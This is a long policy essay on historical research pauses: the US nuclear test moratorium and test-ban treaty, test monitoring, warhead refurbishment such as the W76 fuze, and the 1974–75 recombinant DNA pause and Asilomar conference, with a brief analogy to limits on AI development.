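The 1992 law came from an amendment by three senators, the Republican Mark Hatfield and the Democrats James Exon and George Mitchell. After a nine-month pause, it would have let the government conduct up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996, mainly to improve safety. President George H. W. Bush disliked the restrictions, but he signed the spending bill that contained them, which also funded a giant particle accelerator in his home state of Texas.

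President Clinton never used the 15 tests. He extended the pause in July 1993 and again in 1994, even though China had tested in October 1993. In January 1995 he committed the United States to the pause until a test ban treaty took effect. France broke its own moratorium with six tests in the Pacific between September 1995 and January 1996, drew protests around the world, and then stopped testing permanently. China conducted its last acknowledged test in July 1996.

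The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, but takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia ratified, then withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia said it withdrew to put itself on equal terms with the United States. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that nobody could verify it and that the new stewardship methods were unproven.

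George W. Bush opposed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty but kept the US testing moratorium. Barack Obama also kept the moratorium. He supported the treaty but could not get the votes to ratify it. Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out all of those after the treaty opened for signature.

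### Where zero begins

Every test ban needs a rule for very small releases of nuclear energy. During treaty talks in the late 1970s, President Carter's officials argued at length before settling on a limit of 100 pounds of explosive equivalent, more than two hundred times the largest Los Alamos release. In the 1990s American negotiators at first wanted to allow about four pounds, while France preferred a limit of a few hundred tons. A JASON review then found that very small tests would add little to confidence in existing warheads. In August 1995 Clinton chose the zero-yield standard, which bars any test that releases energy from a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

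A zero-yield test can still release nuclear energy. When a plutonium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. Physicists use *k* for the average number of further fissions each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the chain dies out, and one initial fission leads to 1/(1 − *k*) fissions in total, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* is above 1, the chain grows. At a *k* of 1.2, one fission leads to more than 80 million fissions in the hundredth generation, which compressed plutonium reaches in about a millionth of a second.

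A subcritical experiment keeps *k* below 1 throughout, so it is permitted even though a few nuclei split. In a hydronuclear experiment, *k* may briefly rise slightly above 1 before the metal flies apart. Even releasing as much energy as a thousandth of a pound of explosive takes some 66 trillion fissions. Only a few of the 35 Los Alamos shots reached that point, so most of what Eisenhower authorised would be lawful under the present standard.

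Setting the limit at *k* = 1 ties it to a physical change rather than to a figure that diplomats can bargain upwards. It also means that a state would learn less from cheating slightly. However, the treaty contains neither this number nor a definition of a nuclear explosion, and relies on what the nuclear powers told one another during the negotiations.

Some governments also object to the experiments that are permitted. Mehr News' *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites* reports that the Iranian diplomat Reza Najafi, at a 2026 meeting of the treaty organisation's preparatory commission, questioned whether American subcritical experiments were compatible with the treaty's spirit. Iran had its own quarrel with the United States, which had bombed its nuclear sites, but the complaint is an old one. Subcritical experiments help a country keep its weapons and its weapons designers,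 so a state that hoped a test ban would gradually deprive countries of both has reason to object.

### What monitors can see

The treaty organisation in Vienna already runs most of its monitoring system, although the treaty is not in force. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, told Черненко in the interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the completed system will have 337 stations and laboratories, of which more than 90 per cent are ready. Thirty-two are in Russia, which still sends their data to Vienna.

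Seismometers are the main tool for detecting underground tests. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so they produce different mixtures of waves. Underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and infrasound stations pick up the very low-pitched pressure waves from blasts in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases such as xenon. These can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot, but gas may take weeks to leak out of a tunnel or may never escape.

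Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from its magnitude, *m*. For hard, stable rock a common formula is

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

where *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The designers of the system aimed to detect an ordinary underground explosion of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, and over much of the globe the stations do better. When North Korea tested in 2006 with a yield below one kiloton, more than 20 stations picked it up, though builders had not yet finished the network.

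A country trying to hide a test could use decoupling, which means hanging the device in the middle of a large underground chamber so that the shock is weaker when it reaches the rock. In 1966 American scientists tested this with a nuclear device in a salt cavity in Mississippi and found that it reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. The table applies that factor to the formula above.

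| Yield | Magnitude if the device touches hard rock | Magnitude if fully decoupled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 1 kiloton | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 100 tons | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 tons | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Decoupling on this scale is hard because a one-kiloton explosion needs a chamber some 40 to 50 metres across, deep underground, and the diggers must hide the spoil and seal in the gas. The seismic signal from a given yield also varies with the rock, and disputes arose even under the generous 150-kiloton limit on tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, partly because they had judged Soviet explosions by a scale calibrated in Nevada, where the ground transmits shocks less well.

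Seismic monitoring cannot detect a nuclear yield below a few tons. A subcritical experiment and one that slightly exceeds *k* = 1 may use the same explosives in the same tunnel and shake the ground equally. Only neutron or gamma-ray detectors close to the device could distinguish the two. An inspection team arriving later might find traces, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. In 2023 the American government suggested that nuclear powers could host one another's scientists, with radiation detectors, at subcritical experiments, but no such exchange has resulted.

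### Accusations and the order to resume

Since 2019, American officials have accused Russia of conducting experiments that break the zero-yield standard, and from 2020 they raised doubts about China's test site at Lop Nur. In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide it. China called the charge "entirely unfounded" and an attempt to create excuses for American tests, Singh (2026) reported for Reuters in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*.

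The public evidence doesn't settle whether China tested. The treaty organisation said it had detected no explosion on that date, and American intelligence agencies disagreed on the question, according to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, which summarised a New York Times report. Terry Wallace, a former director of Los Alamos, said he was surprised that DiNanno had made the claim without caveats in such an ambiguous field. The lack of a detection doesn't rule out a test, since the signal from a successfully decoupled test of a few hundred tons could be too weak for the monitors to detect reliably.

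Before this, on 30 October 2025, President Trump had announced that he had told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an arms control podcast, that the Energy Department tests nuclear warheads, not the Department of War, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took Trump to mean explosive tests, and others thought he meant missile tests. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Trump maintained that Russia and China were testing in secret, although his nominee to lead Strategic Command had told Congress there was no firm evidence of it, according to Realitatea de Vrancea's *DONALD TRUMP ANUNȚĂ RELUAREA TESTELOR NUCLEARE AMERICANE*.

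Officials have since narrowed what "equal basis" could mean without settling on one meaning. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in February 2026 that it did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, and that talks with other powers might cover testing and its verification, according to Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). In March, DiNanno told senators that nobody had decided on a testing programme, but he declined to rule out underground explosions. He argued that refraining while others tested put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to Mediafax's *SUA evaluează reluarea testelor nucleare*. NNSA's chemical explosion in Nevada in September 2026, which imitated a decoupled test about 300 metres down, did not show whether nuclear explosions would follow, and the administration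 had still not said clearly.

In an interview broadcast on 15 October, Trump said instead that he wanted to "denuclearise" and was discussing it with Russia and China. No formal negotiation with Beijing had begun, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires* (2026). In mid-November, according to Comănescu, the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov urged the nuclear powers to keep strictly to their voluntary moratoria. He added that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would answer any test with proportionate measures. More than a year after Trump's announcement, nobody had detected or disclosed a US nuclear explosion.

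### Why the current halt has lasted

The 1958 moratorium lasted less than three years and the current one has lasted over thirty, though neither was backed by a treaty in force. The difference is probably due mostly to how much the participants had already learned from testing. By the end of 1958 the United States had exploded nearly 200 devices and the Soviet Union fewer than half as many. Both were still developing small thermonuclear warheads for missiles, and the Soviet Union, which was further behind, broke the moratorium. By 1996 the United States had conducted 1,054 tests, the Soviet Union 715, France 210, and Britain 45, with access to American data as well. Each had designs it trusted and enough records to keep them in service.

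The United States would therefore lose more than it gained from a general return to testing. Experts consulted by Losey (2025) for Defense News agreed that other countries would follow an American test and get a chance to catch up. China has the most to gain. It stopped after only 45 tests, and the Pentagon estimates that its stockpile grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2024. The argument that every country has tested enough is weakest for China. This makes the American accusations about Lop Nur more plausible, because China has a motive to test, but it does not prove them.

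Monitoring helps because the tests that are easiest to hide are also the least useful. Thorn and Westervelt judged that hydronuclear experiments could contribute "essentially nothing" to the design of new boosted weapons. To prove a new two-stage warhead, a country would probably need explosions of several kilotons, which the network would record unless the decoupling worked almost perfectly. An experienced laboratory could still learn something about a primary from a hidden test of a few hundred tons. DiNanno's "intolerable disadvantage" therefore depends on how large the alleged Chinese explosion was and how many others there were.

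A country that caught another cheating could also resume testing. Clinton said in 1995 that he would be prepared to leave the treaty, which lets any member withdraw on six months' notice, if the annual assessment found that a crucial warhead type could no longer be certified without a test. American planners have assumed that they could fire a simple test within 6 to 10 months of an order and a fully instrumented one in two to three years. That makes a sudden breakout less rewarding than it was in 1961, when the Soviet Union had secretly prepared its test series and the United States needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric testing. But the same readiness could end the moratorium quickly, because Russia has promised to match any American test.

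## How nuclear weapons improved while testing was stopped

The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992, but it has made its warheads better at destroying targets. The most thoroughly documented example is the W76, the most numerous warhead in the American stockpile, which submarines carry on Trident missiles. When the National Nuclear Security Administration began refurbishing it in 2008, engineers kept its explosive power the same and replaced the fuze, which controls when the warhead detonates. By one calculation, a single refurbished W76 is about as effective against a missile silo as three of the older ones.

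### How the W76's new fuze works

A silo is an underground concrete shaft, and a warhead has to explode very close to destroy one. The US military assumes that the strongest Russian silos can withstand a blast pressure of 10,000 pounds per square inch. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) describes a dome-shaped region above each silo where a 100-kiloton explosion would put at least that much pressure on the silo and destroy it.

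Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half its warheads land. If a warhead destroys the target whenever it lands within a distance *R*, its chance of success is roughly

*P* = 1 − (½)ˣ, where *x* = (*R* / CEP)²

The Trident II missile has a CEP of about 100 metres. For a W76 attacking the strongest silos, *R* is also about 100 metres, so the chance of destroying one is one half. The usual ways to raise that chance are a bigger explosion, which increases *R*, or better guidance, which reduces the CEP. The new fuze raises it without either, by using the height of the dome as well as its width.

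The old fuze detonated the warhead at a height fixed in advance. Warheads come down at a slant, so one that was heading slightly too far could pass through the dome and explode beyond it. The new fuze corrects for this in three steps:

1. It measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, where the air is too thin to have slowed it much.
2. It compares that altitude with the planned path. If the warhead is too high, it will land long, and if it is too low, it will land short.
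3. It sets the height of burst so that a warhead heading long explodes inside the dome.

The fuze cannot correct for a warhead that falls well short, because the warhead hits the ground before it reaches the dome. Planners therefore aim about one CEP past the silo, so that most errors are overshoots, which the fuze can correct for.

### What "three times" means

Kristensen and colleagues estimated that a refurbished warhead had an 86 per cent chance of destroying one of the strongest silos. A warhead with the old fuze had a chance of a little under half, so it would take three of them to achieve about the same result. They therefore concluded that the new fuze had tripled the killing power of the W76 force, and that the killing power of American ballistic missiles as a whole had increased by "a factor of roughly three".

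The new fuze less than doubled the chance that a single W76 warhead would destroy a missile silo, but it cut the number of warheads needed for a given degree of certainty by two-thirds. Russia had 136 missile silos in 2017. If misses are independent, aiming two refurbished warheads at each silo, 272 in all, would leave about three silos standing, compared with about 37 if the warheads had old fuzes. Matching the new result with old fuzes would take six warheads per silo, or 816 in all, and US submarines carried only 506 W76s at the time.

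These results depend on the assumed strength of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues believe that almost all hardened targets can withstand only about 2,000 pounds per square inch. Against those, the old fuze gave an 83 per cent chance of destroying the target, and the new one gives 99 per cent. The assumed yield matters much less. *United States nuclear weapons 2022* (2022) lists the warhead at 90 kilotons instead of 100, but the destructive radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. The lower figure therefore reduces the radius by less than 4 per cent.

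The calculation also leaves out much of what could go wrong in a real attack. If one warhead in ten failed to arrive or detonate, the 86 per cent would fall to 77, and about seven silos would survive an attack with two warheads each. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of American weapons meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, lists reliability among the constraints on such attacks, along with fratricide, in which the first explosion damages or deflects the next warhead, and launch on warning, in which the enemy fires its missiles before the attack arrives. The figure of three is a fair estimate of what the fuze contributed, but not a prediction of how a war would go.

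### The dispute over whether it was an upgrade

American officials had intended the improvement. The technology came from a similar fuze that the Navy had commissioned in the early 1980s for the W88, a more powerful submarine warhead. In a 1994 study, the Defense and Energy departments found that an adjustable fuze would make the W76 much more effective against hard targets, so fewer warheads could cover the Russian target list. The Air Force's main silo-destroying missile, the MX, was due to retire under an arms control treaty, and the Navy had only 400 W88s. In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programme, wrote that "just by changing the fuze" the W76 could meet the requirement for hard targets.

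The fuze sits in the tip of the reentry body, the cone that protects the warhead on its way down, and is separate from the nuclear explosive. Engineers could therefore test it in missile flights without a nuclear explosion, and the Navy planned five such flights between 2001 and 2008. Before the refurbishment, about 20 per cent of American submarine warheads could destroy hard targets. *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* (Kristensen, 2017) estimated that all of them could by 2017.

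NNSA nevertheless maintained that the refurbished W76 "does not provide new military capabilities". The Obama administration had promised in 2010 not to add any. Physics Today's *Did a warhead’s refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) contrasted NNSA's denial with Pentagon budget papers for 2016, which said the fuze added "an efficient hard target kill capability" to submarine missiles. There was a similar argument in Britain, which uses the same reentry body. Its defence secretary, Des Browne, told the BBC that the fuze was not an upgrade, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Small Fuze Big Effect* disputed this, citing Nanos's article. NNSA's claim is wrong for the W76, though it is defensible for the explosive, which did not change, and for the submarine force as a whole, since the W88 could already destroy silos.

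Russian specialists disagreed about how much this mattered. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization*, the retired general Vladimir Dvorkin called the improvement relatively insignificant and said the United States would not use such a light warhead against silos. Nanos and the budget papers contradict him on silos. Alexey Arbatov, an arms control scholar, accepted that the fuze worked but doubted that Moscow was worried, because Russia was putting new heavy missiles into the same vulnerable silos. Alexander Yermakov thought Kristensen tended to dramatise, and pointed out that Russia would still have its submarines and road-mobile missiles.

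Yermakov's point that Russia could still retaliate after losing every silo is the best answer to the more alarming conclusions of 2017. But Kristensen and colleagues also worried about how Russian commanders would react in a crisis. Russia had 15 minutes' warning or less, half what the United States had, and a greater threat to its silos gave it more reason to fire before it could rule out a false alarm. Another contributor to the Russian collection, Alexander Antonov, took the fuze as a sign that American planners still hoped to win a nuclear war by striking first. He suggested that Russia might have to exceed the limits on deployed warheads in New START, the treaty then in force.

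### From repair to new design

The table lists the main American programmes in order, from simple repair to the design of a new warhead. The W76 refurbishment falls between the two.

| Programme | What changes | Basis for certifying it without a nuclear test | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W88 Alteration 370 | Ageing non-nuclear parts | Bench and flight tests of the new parts | Production finished in 2025 |
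| W76-1 | Life extension with the new fuze | Flight tests; explosive power unchanged | In service, with a newer reentry body in production |
| B61-12 | One guided bomb replaces most older B61s | Component and flight tests; existing B61 nuclear design | Production finished in December 2024 |
| B61-13 | A more powerful variant of the B61-12 | Test data and methods from the B61-12 | Deliveries under way |
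| Reliable Replacement Warhead | New design with wider margins | Simulation, and records of a tested but never deployed primary | Cancelled in 2009 |
| W93 | New warhead and reentry body | Nuclear parts drawn from deployed or tested designs | Engineering development |

The W76 has kept changing since its new fuze entered service. In 2019 the Navy deployed a version with a yield of 8 kilotons, less than a tenth of the original, which gave the President a smaller option on the same missile. In May 2026 NNSA delivered the first Mk4B, a new reentry body for the warhead. *NNSA Delivers First Mk4B Nuclear Warhead Reentry Body to the Navy* (Collins, 2026) reports that reusing an earlier approval from the W76-1 programme helped the Pantex Plant finish three months early. The plant's manager described the new components as an improvement to the existing weapon.

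Aircraft have carried the B61 nuclear bomb since 1968. The B61-12 replaced most of its older versions and, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *B61-12 System Production Ends, Sustainment Begins*, should last at least 20 years. Its guided tail improves accuracy, which can substitute for explosive power. Because the destructive radius grows with the cube root of the yield, halving the average miss distance helps about as much as an eightfold increase in yield. Engineers can test the guidance by dropping bombs without their nuclear material.

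The Pentagon announced the B61-13 in October 2023, and Pantex finished the first one in May 2025, almost a year early. The bomb combines the accuracy and safety features of the B61-12 with a higher yield, comparable to that of the older B61-7. According to the Berliner Zeitung's *Neue US-Atombombe*, the programme went so fast mainly because engineers could reuse the B61-12's design, test data and assembly methods. Officials have not published the yield, but UA.News' *US begins deliveries of B61-13 nuclear bombs for strategic bombers* cites an estimate by Kristensen of 360 kilotons. It also cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate of about 50 bombs. NNSA plans to make one fewer B61-12 for every B61-13, so the total should not rise. Williams said the new bomb is for "certain harder and large-area military targets".

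The Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress first funded in late 2004, would have gone further by replacing existing warheads with a new design. Cold War designers had packed as much power as they could into small, light warheads, which left thin performance margins. The new warhead would be heavier, easier to make and safer to handle, with enough margin that the laboratories could certify it without a nuclear test. In March 2007 NNSA chose a proposal from Livermore, with a primary based on one the laboratory had tested before the moratorium but never deployed. JASON reviewed the plans that year and found that the case for certification needed more work. The laboratories' 2006 estimate of pit lifetimes had already weakened one argument for replacing warheads. Congress wanted a fuller nuclear strategy before paying for a new weapon and cut off funding from fiscal 2008. The Obama administration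 dropped the programme in 2009.

The W93 warhead has revived part of the idea. Work on it began at Los Alamos in 2022. Seapower's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026) describes it as the first American programme for a new warhead and reentry system in nearly four decades. In 2026 the Pentagon approved its move from early design to engineering development, in which the Navy has to show that factories can make it. GSMinfo's *США перевели програму нової ядерної боєголовки W93 на наступний етап* reports, citing an NNSA fact sheet, that the W93 needs no new explosive test because its main nuclear components will follow designs already in service or previously tested. According to Report's *США испытали корпус перспективной термоядерной боеголовки W93* (2026), NNSA flew a W93 body on a small research rocket in September 2026 to measure the forces on it, and Sandia will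 use the data to design the warhead's non-nuclear parts. Production should start in the mid-2030s.

Every programme in the table stays close to designs the United States has already tested, because simulation is least reliable for unfamiliar designs. The moratorium has therefore limited how much new American warheads can differ from tested ones, but it has not stopped the laboratories from combining proven nuclear parts in new ways. Confidence in the W93 will depend on how closely it follows the tested designs, which outsiders cannot check because the details are secret.

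### Stewardship, production and competition

For most of the moratorium, the government presented this work as maintenance, but it no longer does. The Biden administration wrote in its 2022 nuclear policy review that "a partial refurbishment strategy no longer serves our interests", according to the Congressional Research Service. In April 2026 Williams told Congress that NNSA would "no longer be defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. He described a team, set up in 2025, that aims to demonstrate new kinds of weapon within two years and have them ready for the military within another two. He requested $499 million for this and related work. Another warhead, the W80-5, is also being developed for a future sea-launched cruise missile.

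In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) said the United States was in "a capabilities race" rather than an arms race with Russia or China. He argued that rivals would have less reason to introduce novel weapons if the United States could quickly make specialised ones. He was describing a competition in the quality of nuclear weapons 34 years after the last American test.

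Refurbishment plausibly made the moratorium politically acceptable, but the evidence is thin. Military leaders who might have demanded a return to testing instead got warheads that lasted longer and, in the case of the W76, could destroy more. President Clinton had made the stewardship programme a condition of backing a test ban, but that condition concerned confidence in the existing weapons. Nobody has shown that the W76's better fuze helped to keep any official supporting the moratorium.

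Others see refurbishment as a way of continuing an arms competition under cover of maintenance. Kristensen and colleagues argued that officials were so focused on cutting the number of warheads that they overlooked how much more each one could do. The Stimson Center's *Gambling on Armageddon* puts the cost of modernising the American arsenal at $1.7 trillion over 30 years and warns that it may speed up "a looming nuclear arms race". Russia also renewed its missiles and submarines during its own moratorium, and Arbatov noted in 2017 that it had done more of this than the United States over the previous decade.

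The second reading has better support, because officials' own papers document the gain in capability, but refurbishment probably did both. The people who wanted to end nuclear explosions succeeded, but weapons kept improving, which some had hoped a test ban would also prevent.

The moratorium stopped only nuclear explosions, so engineers remained free to work on fuzes, guidance and flight tests. An AI freeze that covered only pretraining would leave a similar gap, since developers have other ways to improve a finished model. In 1980, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a broader freeze, calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft that deliver them. A freeze like that would have blocked the W76's new fuze. It would also have been harder to sustain, because the Navy uses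 missile flight tests to check that its old weapons still work.

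## The recombinant DNA pause and the 1975 Asilomar conference

Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. When they lifted the pause in February 1975, they adopted a graded scale that matched each kind of experiment to a set of precautions and kept only a few kinds off limits. Test-ban negotiators, by contrast, eventually drew a single line at the point where a chain reaction sustains itself.

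### The experiment Paul Berg put off

The worry began with an experiment that Berg was preparing at Stanford University in 1971. He planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to bacterial genes, and hoped the virus would carry the genes into animal cells grown in the laboratory. His graduate student Janet Mertz also wondered whether the virus's DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells.

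In June Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object to putting such genes into a gut bacterium. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the step that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by the NIH director who later issued the government's rules. The evidence on SV40 was reassuring but incomplete. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccine given to millions of people, and nobody had found a change in their cancer rates.

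The technique became much easier in 1972, when a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points. Mertz found that it leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces of DNA cut with it can join, whatever organisms they came from. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids and put the result into *E. coli*. When Boyer described the work at a conference in June 1973, somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy gave the job to Berg.

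By 1974 other researchers were asking for plasmids, and some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. That April, Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they decided to ask everybody to stop such experiments.

### What the letter asked for

Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer and eight others signed the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked scientists to put off two types of experiment. Type 1 covered the transfer of resistance or toxin genes and the creation of plasmids with new combinations of resistance. Type 2 covered the joining of DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses.

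They asked only for care in joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. They urged caution because many animal cells contain DNA sequences similar to those of tumour viruses. Biologists had already put toad and fruit-fly DNA into *E. coli* and could continue to do so.

Berg's group conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee.

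The request stopped work that was already under way. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, told colleagues in a memorandum that he would stop his type 1 experiments. Other molecular biology continued, and nobody outside the laboratory lost a service, because there had "as yet been no practical application" of the technique (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*).

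### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, and about a third came from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed nothing until the meeting ended.

Three working groups had prepared reports, one on plasmids and phages, one on animal viruses, and one on DNA from animals and other complex organisms. The plasmid group proposed such detailed restrictions that James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, called for ending the pause without imposing them. The virus group thought existing precautions for tumour viruses would be enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted scientists to wait for safer carriers of the DNA.

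To resolve the argument, Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, urged his colleagues to design bacteria, plasmids and phages that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. This is called biological containment, whereas cabinets, filters and airlocks provide physical containment. Some phage specialists stayed up that night and sketched a safer phage by morning.

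The lawyers spoke on the third evening. One of them, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that they had warned the scientists that "there would be others who would step in" if they were not careful. Another, Roger Dworkin, described the lawsuits that could follow if somebody fell ill. The organising committee then worked through the night on a statement. The next morning, the participants voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's wording, "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, opposed the statement as a whole.

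### How the halt became a sorting rule

Berg and colleagues described four levels of precaution in their statement. At the lowest, workers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke. The second added safety cabinets for anything that might create a spray and banned pipetting by mouth. The third required gloves and a room kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings so that air would not leak out. The fourth called for airlocks, showers on leaving, and treatment of exhaust air and waste. Researchers were to choose the level that best matched the estimated risk, and for riskier work they also had to use weakened organisms.

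NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules straight after the conference, and Fredrickson issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explained how they worked. Each experiment got two ratings. The physical rating ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated maximum-security laboratory. For work in *E. coli*, the biological rating ran from EK1 to EK3:

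- EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which does not usually settle in the gut, with plasmids or phages unlikely to spread.
- EK2 meant a host or carrier altered so that the inserted DNA had no more than one chance in 100 million of surviving outside the laboratory.
- EK3 meant an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

The ratings depended mainly on where the DNA came from and how well the researcher had characterised it. An unsorted mixture of bird DNA needed P3 and EK2. If the researcher purified one fragment to 99 per cent and showed that it carried no harmful genes, either rating could drop by one step. Human and monkey DNA was the most restricted because it was most likely to contain viruses that infect people.

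Berg's postponed experiment, putting SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, shows what happened to a type 2 experiment under each set of rules.

| Date | Status of the experiment |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1971 | Berg postpones it himself |
| July 1974 | Berg's group asks all scientists to defer it |
| February 1975 | Allowed at the third level of precaution, with a host and carrier shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory |
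| June 1976 | Allowed at P4 with EK2, or at P3 with EK3 |
| After copying and proof that the DNA is harmless | Allowed at P3 with EK2 |

In practice, the pause on this class of work lasted well beyond the February 1975 vote that ended it, because the weakened organisms the experiments needed were still under development. By January 1977 NIH had certified three EK2 combinations, but nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so researchers needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

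The 1976 guidelines turned the halt on some type 1 experiments into a standing ban, though they provided for a review at least once a year. They prohibited the transfer of drug resistance to microbes that did not acquire it naturally, if that could compromise a medicine. They also barred the cloning, or copying in bacteria, of genes for very potent toxins and of DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms. Researchers could not release any engineered organism into the environment, and they needed special permission to grow more than ten litres of organisms that made a harmful product.

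Scientists rated their own experiments in their grant applications, and NIH's reviewers checked the ratings. Every institution doing the work needed a committee to inspect its facilities. By January 1977, the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and two other federal agencies had extended the rules to their own grant holders. Agencies could withhold money from researchers who broke the rules, but the rules did not cover work without federal funding (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

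### Who complied, and why

Accounts of the pause agree that scientists kept to it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed" despite protests. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study of what the episode could teach people worried about AI, says the same. Nobody inspected laboratories, however, so the claim means only that no violation came to light.

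It is still plausible, because the conditions were unusually good. The field was small, and its leaders had signed the letter. Most researchers depended on public grants, chiefly from NIH, and were unlikely to defy a request that their main funder took seriously, though Grace notes that nobody used funding to enforce the pause. Berg's group had also kept the list of experiments short, partly so that others would accept it. Researchers lost little by waiting when a conference was only months away, and a scientist who broke the pause could not claim credit for the work without revealing the violation.

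The Soviet Union sent three respected scientists to Asilomar who hid their links to its secret biological weapons programme, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). One of them closed the conference by saying that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West after decades of official hostility, and some molecular biologists had agreed to work on weapons in return for large increases in funding. They wanted to use recombinant DNA to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains, according to a National Defense University study.

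The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. According to the National Academies, President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had continued a major secret programme into the early 1990s. The programme's documents are still classified, so it is not known whether Soviet laboratories carried out type 1 or type 2 experiments during the seven-month pause. They may not yet have been able to, but the pause did not bind them, and the other participants could not have detected a breach.

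### The scientists as their own judges

Critics objected from the start that the people who wanted to do the research were also deciding whether it was safe. Berg chose the final guest list himself. During the conference, members of the activist group Science for the People, some of them molecular biologists, circulated an open letter arguing that such decisions "must not be made without public participation." They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say.

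There is good evidence for this kind of bias. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and the conference organiser Maxine Singer all noticed scientists who considered their own experiments safe and other people's risky. There were also financial interests. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and the South Seattle Emerald describes how the application was kept quiet. Cohen and Boyer later complained of pressure in the other direction, claiming that people at Asilomar had been afraid to speak or vote against the restrictions.

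The organisers also left the military use of the technique and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. They excluded weapons on the grounds that the 1972 treaty already dealt with them. The historian Sheldon Krimsky objected that the participants considered only experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses and misuse.

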